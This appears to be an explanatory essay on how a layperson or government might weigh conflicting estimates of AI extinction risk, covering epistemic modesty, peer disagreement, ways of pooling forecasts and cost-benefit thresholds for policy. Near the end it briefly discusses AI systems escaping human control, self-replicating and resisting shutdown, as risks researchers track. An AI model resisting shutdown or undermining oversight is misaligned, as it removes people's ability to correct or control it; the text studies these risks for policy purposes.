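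A fairer way to compare two people is to have them forecast the same event. Yudkowsky did this with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects AI progress to be smoother. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. If Ruth had thought the two equally reliable on the pace of AI progress, she should now think there is about a two in three chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide. She would need dozens of such comparisons to be sure. Neither man yet has a scored forecast on whether people can keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

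## How should a non-expert, or a government, weigh the three?

Ruth can't check most of the evidence she has collected. Suppose she has read Ines's argument and found it convincing, and would put the risk of extinction at 20% if she had never seen a survey. But she knows that the median AI researcher gave 5%. Epistemic modesty is the view that she should give her own reasoning no more weight than that of others equally well placed to judge, and many of the people who answer surveys know far more about AI than she does.

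### The case for deference

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, defended a strong form of modesty in 2017. He begins with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the other two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. Over thousands of trees, he will do better by averaging their estimates than by always siding with either person. Adam can follow the same reasoning, so he should move to 60% too.

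Adam may feel that he is then ignoring what he knows about leaves. Lewis answers that the 80% already includes it. If Adam moved to 60% and then went back up to 70% because the leaves still looked right to him, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

Lewis then extends the argument to crowds, whose independent errors partly cancel out, and to experts. He compares a specialist's judgement to an atomic clock and a layperson's to a sundial, which is no use to anyone who can see the clock. He expects that most attempts to justify not deferring to experts by exposing their biases will fail, because the critic still has to show that their own judgement is better. His practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

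The first step is sound whenever two people are equally reliable. The later steps depend on facts about the experts, and they apply poorly to AI extinction. Researchers' errors are probably far from independent, and nobody has the equivalent of an atomic clock, because the subject doesn't offer the feedback that produces reliable judgement. Under the last part of Lewis's rule, Ruth should therefore have little confidence in her 20%, but the rule doesn't give her another figure.

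### The case for judging for yourself

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. His premise is that institutions differ in how strongly they reward people for being right. An amateur can't expect to beat the stock market, since anyone who notices a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price. But the officials running Japan's central bank had little to lose personally from a bad policy, and Yudkowsky thinks he could be confident that the economists who criticised them were right.

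He also argues that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. If your only evidence were that you seem to be awake, you would have to assign a substantial chance to being asleep. But waking experience contains a lot of evidence that dreams lack, even though dreamers don't notice the difference, so you can be more confident that you are awake. Similarly, a person who has studied probability and practised correcting their own mistakes needn't rate themselves as average among people who think they reason well, a group that includes cranks.

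His third complaint is that nobody applies modesty consistently. Most people in the world believe in God, so a modest atheist should move a long way towards their view. If the atheist replies that only scientists or philosophers count, they have used their own judgement to choose the experts. Lewis accepts some of this and gives theism a 10% chance, partly because some very thoughtful people believe in it.

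Yudkowsky does defer to particular people who have shown better judgement than his. He once spent about two months writing a script to teach people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of a colleague who wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he became reluctant to disagree with her. He also warns against finding broken institutions everywhere. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, says that a sloppy thinker will always find some reason to dismiss the physicists.

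Lewis thinks the dispute comes down to two claims: that experts often fail badly enough for a careful outsider to beat them, and that outsiders can tell when this has happened. The first is plausible, but there is little evidence for the second, since a few successes don't show how often outsiders are wrong when they are confident that experts have failed. Lewis credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, its early attention to AI, and little else.

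On AI extinction, the two men's criticisms can both be right. The experts lack the conditions for reliable judgement, and so does everyone who disagrees with them. When Ruth finds a weakness in the experts' position, she should put less trust in their estimate of 5%, but that doesn't make her own estimate of 20% more accurate.

A specific error is different, because other people can check it. Grace didn't need a better track record than Armstrong and Sotala to show that their spreadsheet was wrong. If Ruth thinks she has found such an error, she could follow Lewis's suggestion to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

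### When equals disagree

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. Kelly (2006) counts people as epistemic peers on a question if they are equals both in general qualities, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. In David Christensen's example, you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. If you are both equally good at arithmetic, you should become much less sure of $43.

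Elga's *Reflection and disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view, on which you give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga argues that if you could favour your own answer instead, a hundred disagreements with a friend about bills would lead you to the absurd conclusion that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were therefore better at arithmetic, even though you hadn't checked a single answer.

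Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, as if the first had no more reason for their opinion than the second. Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the right response depends on the original evidence as well as the disagreement, so the first person should move less than the second.

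Kelly is right that someone who read the evidence correctly is in a different position from someone who misread it, but this is hard to use as advice because both think they read it correctly. Kelly's point helps most when someone can check part of the reasoning. Christensen points out that if your friend's answer for each person's share had been larger than the whole bill, you could have dismissed it.

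The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on nearly every interesting question, since they have intelligent friends who disagree with them about it. Elga replies that large disputes are connected to others. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so neither has to regard the other as a peer on the subject. The same is true of the AI dispute, in which Soares and a typical sceptic disagree about whether trained systems will have goals, how much a system can achieve through intelligence alone, and which outcome should be the default. Each can think the other unreliable on the whole subject without violating the equal weight view.

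Ruth can't use that excuse, because she has no settled opinions on those connected questions. She is closer to Oliver, who has to decide between two people without knowing anything about trees. She therefore has a better reason to average the experts' views than the experts have to average their views with each other's.

### Acting without a field of experts

Deferring to experts also requires that the relevant experts exist. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, discussed how to act when no such field of experts exists. He was forecasting when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world, not whether it would kill everyone. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. Forecasting this draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or qualification covers all of them. He wrote that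 relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

Karnofsky sympathised with people who find the idea too wild and its supporters too few and too alike. But he rejected their conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field to reach a consensus, because a person who always insists on one will never be among the first to notice an important problem. He compared waiting to a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and climate science didn't exist yet, where it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions. He also thought that taking the claim seriously was the best way to find out if it was wrong, because critics rarely bother with ideas that nobody acts on.

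The last argument applies equally to every fringe idea, including many bad ones, so it needs a filter. Karnofsky's organisation investigated first, writing technical reports and paying outside specialists to review them, and he says the hypothesis survived. That is better than nothing, though the same funder chose the questions and the reviewers. His argument is a good defence of spending money and attention on a possible danger before experts agree about it, but it gives no reason to be confident that the danger is real.

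### Counting the same evidence twice

Ruth's survey, Omar's twenty cases and Ines's argument all gave 5%. This agreement should make Ruth more confident only to the extent that the three sources are separate, and they may overlap. The researchers in the survey may have read arguments like Ines's, and some probably thought about what humans did to other species. Ines may have chosen her 25% for unintended aims partly because people she respects had given similar figures.

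Treating such sources as independent can produce ridiculous results. Suppose Ben starts at 1%. An estimate of 5% from a source he trusts completely would multiply his odds by about 5.2. If he treats Ruth, Omar and Ines as three separate pieces of evidence, each of that strength, his odds become

1/99 × 5.2³ ≈ 1.4, or a probability of 59%

Clara starts at 20%, so each estimate of 5% divides her odds by 4.75, and after three she is at 0.2%. Ben and Clara have heard only "5%", yet they are now further apart than when they started. If all three estimates came from the same material, both should have stopped at 5%.

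The overlap isn't total, and Ruth can judge it by asking what each estimate adds. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey hardly knew the main argument for the risk, so their estimates overlap less with Ines's argument but are also less informed. The safety researchers' estimates are better informed and overlap with it almost completely. Ruth can't count the safety researchers as experts who know the arguments and then count the arguments again as separate support.

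Survey designers could make this easier by asking respondents for two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one for what they believe after allowing for other people's opinions. Lewis recommends keeping these apart. Suppose Beatrice's own estimate is 40%, but she reports 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and a third person, Charlie, reports 40% from his own inspection of the tree. The average of the three reports is 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, whereas the average of their own estimates is 53%.

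### Turning three numbers into one

Suppose Ruth still wants a single figure. She has 0.38% from the superforecasters in the XPT, 3% from its AI experts and 25% from the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit. The plain average is

(0.38% + 3% + 25%) / 3 = 9.5%

She could instead average the logarithms of the odds, as with the two camps of experts, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds:

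(0.0038 × 0.031 × 0.333)^(1/3) ≈ 0.034, or a probability of 3.3%

Before choosing between these answers, she should notice that both mix estimates of different outcomes. The first two figures are for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the third is for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. If she guesses that extinction caused by AI makes up 40% of the third figure, it drops from 25% to 10% and both answers fall.

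| Pooling rule | Original figures | Lowest estimate changed to one in a million | 25% changed to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.5% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The plain average is right if one of the three groups has the correct probability and Ruth considers each equally likely to be that group. Most of the average then comes from the highest estimate, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 25% contributes more than eight percentage points. If the superforecasters lowered their estimate to one in a million, the average would hardly change.

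The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which all three groups are trying to measure the same thing and each is wrong by some factor, as likely too high as too low. Its weakness is that a single estimate of zero makes the answer zero. Its advantage is that the result doesn't depend on whether Ruth pools the estimates before or after the groups update. If all three groups learn of new evidence that triples their odds, she gets 9.3% either way. With the plain average, she gets 24% if she pools first and 20% if they update first.

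Both rules fail when people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two coins land out of sight. Someone tells you only that the first is heads, and tells your friend only that the second is heads. Each of you gives a 50% chance that both are heads, and any average of the two estimates is 50%. But either of you would have said 0% after hearing "tails", so once you exchange estimates, you can both be certain that both coins are heads. To make a similar correction, Ruth would have to know what the three groups based their estimates on, and she mostly knows that they used the same public arguments.

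### One number or a range

Ruth can defend any of 2.3%, 3.3%, 4.5% and 9.5%, and her evidence doesn't favour one over the others, so "somewhere between 0.4% and 10%" describes her opinion more faithfully than "about 5%". A single number is more faithful when the evidence would lead reasonable people to nearly the same estimate, as it does for a car insurer.

Ranges have problems too. Somebody has to choose the ends, and Ruth's range leaves out both Soares's 77% and the sceptics who say one in a million. New evidence can also widen a range. News that triples the odds would turn hers into 1.2% to 25%. And a person who starts with a range from 0% to 100% can never narrow it, because no ordinary evidence will move either end.

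If she has to make a decision by comparing expected costs, she'll still need a single number. If she thinks 0.4% and 10% are equally likely to be right, she should use their average, 5.2%. The range is still worth reporting, because it shows other people that new evidence could change her estimate a lot.

Better methods might narrow the range a little. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of catastrophe. It found no single best method, but it did find that researchers often keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. It recommends wider use of structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. Much of the range would probably remain,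 since the XPT used a similar process for months without bringing its two main groups together. As Beard and colleagues explain, this is because people's starting opinions matter far more when evidence is sparse than they do in most of science.

They nevertheless think society needs numbers. Anyone deciding which danger to work on first, or whether a technology that reduces one risk is worth the others it creates, has to compare how large the risks are.

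### What a government owes the people who pay

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't act on a hunch the way a private person can. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts, but they hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Officials could justify the loss to the companies and users who benefit from such models only by citing a probability that nobody can explain. For this reason, they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and they give little attention to the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk.

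One reply is that doing nothing also depends on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commented, fairly, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call restrictions unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a stronger justification for stopping people than for leaving them alone. But a company that released a dangerous system would also be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and who could demand a justification too.

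Governments also restrict things without an agreed probability of harm. A drug company has to test a new drug before selling it, and officials don't first have to estimate the chance that it kills people. Officials can defend the rule to the company because the company knows much more about the drug than patients do and is in the best position to test it. A similar argument could support compulsory testing of advanced AI. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in that case.

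They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. These policies should also be good enough if the risk is high, because a government that plans only for the low end of the range has still chosen an estimate.

### When the number matters

A rough calculation shows which decisions depend on the disputed figure. Count only the 8 billion people now alive, and value each life at $1 million, which is much less than American regulators use. Extinction then costs $8,000 trillion. A measure is worth taking if

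risk × share of the risk it removes × $8,000 trillion > its cost

The costs and shares in the table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit if risk is 0.4% | Benefit if risk is 10% | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and safety research | $0.05 trillion | 1% | $0.32 trillion | $8 trillion | 0.06% |
| One-year delay of the most advanced systems | $5 trillion | 5% | $1.6 trillion | $40 trillion | 1.25% |
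| Ban lasting decades | $500 trillion | 50% | $16 trillion | $400 trillion | 12.5% |

On these figures, a government should pay for the testing and reject the ban whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. Only the decision about the delay depends on which estimate is right, and the choice between pooling rules doesn't change that decision, because 3.3% and 9.5% are both well above the 1.25% threshold.

The share of the risk that a measure removes can matter more than the size of the risk. If the delay removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 5%, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 12.5%. If the delay let a less careful developer catch up and raised the risk, it would be a mistake at a risk of 0.4% and a worse one at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would backfire is therefore more important than their doubts about p(doom), and it needs separate evidence.

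The choice of measures also depends on the value placed on survival. Some people count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any measure is justified at almost any probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Counting only living people avoids this problem and still justifies the cheap measures.

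A single p(doom) also leaves out what a government most needs to know, which is how the risk would change if it acted. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers saw one coming and everybody was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. Some low estimates of AI risk similarly assume that governments will step in. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how their forecasts would change under different policies.

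They also suggest using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. A defence ministry prepares for a war over Taiwan without waiting for its analysts to agree on how likely one is. They are writing about the arrival of human-level AI, but the approach suits extinction risk as well. Officials still need probabilities to decide which scenarios deserve a plan, and they don't make one for an alien invasion. But deciding that a scenario is plausible takes much less precision than choosing between 3% and 9%.

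### How an international report handles the dispute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the main official attempt to inform governments, describes disagreements and the reasons for them. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Narayanan, and Kapoor belonged to the writing group. People with such different views could all take part because the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't claim to represent the opinion of any one contributor.

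Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. They call the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control uncertain. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They write that a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. For each of these, they set out what researchers have observed and what nobody knows yet. They write that experts don't agree on which abilities would be enough, and that current systems don't have them.

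This approach has clear advantages over a pooled number. A reader can see which part of the question a new experiment bears on, and officials can explain the evidence to the people a rule would affect. But "uncertain" could mean 0.1% or 30%, which a finance ministry would treat very differently. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting it in December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the following spring, the best figure in LEAP's survey was 3.1 hours.

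Governments can deal with the second problem by deciding in advance what they will do when the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues propose explicit triggers for rethinking a policy, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists abilities that researchers can already track, including self-replication and resistance to being shut down. It warns that finding one of these abilities doesn't show that a system could escape control altogether.

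A rule that tightened restrictions once a model showed several of these abilities in realistic tests could appeal to both sides. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration should expect it to impose very little burden, since their median estimate of the chance that evaluators would find such a combination by 2030 was 1%.
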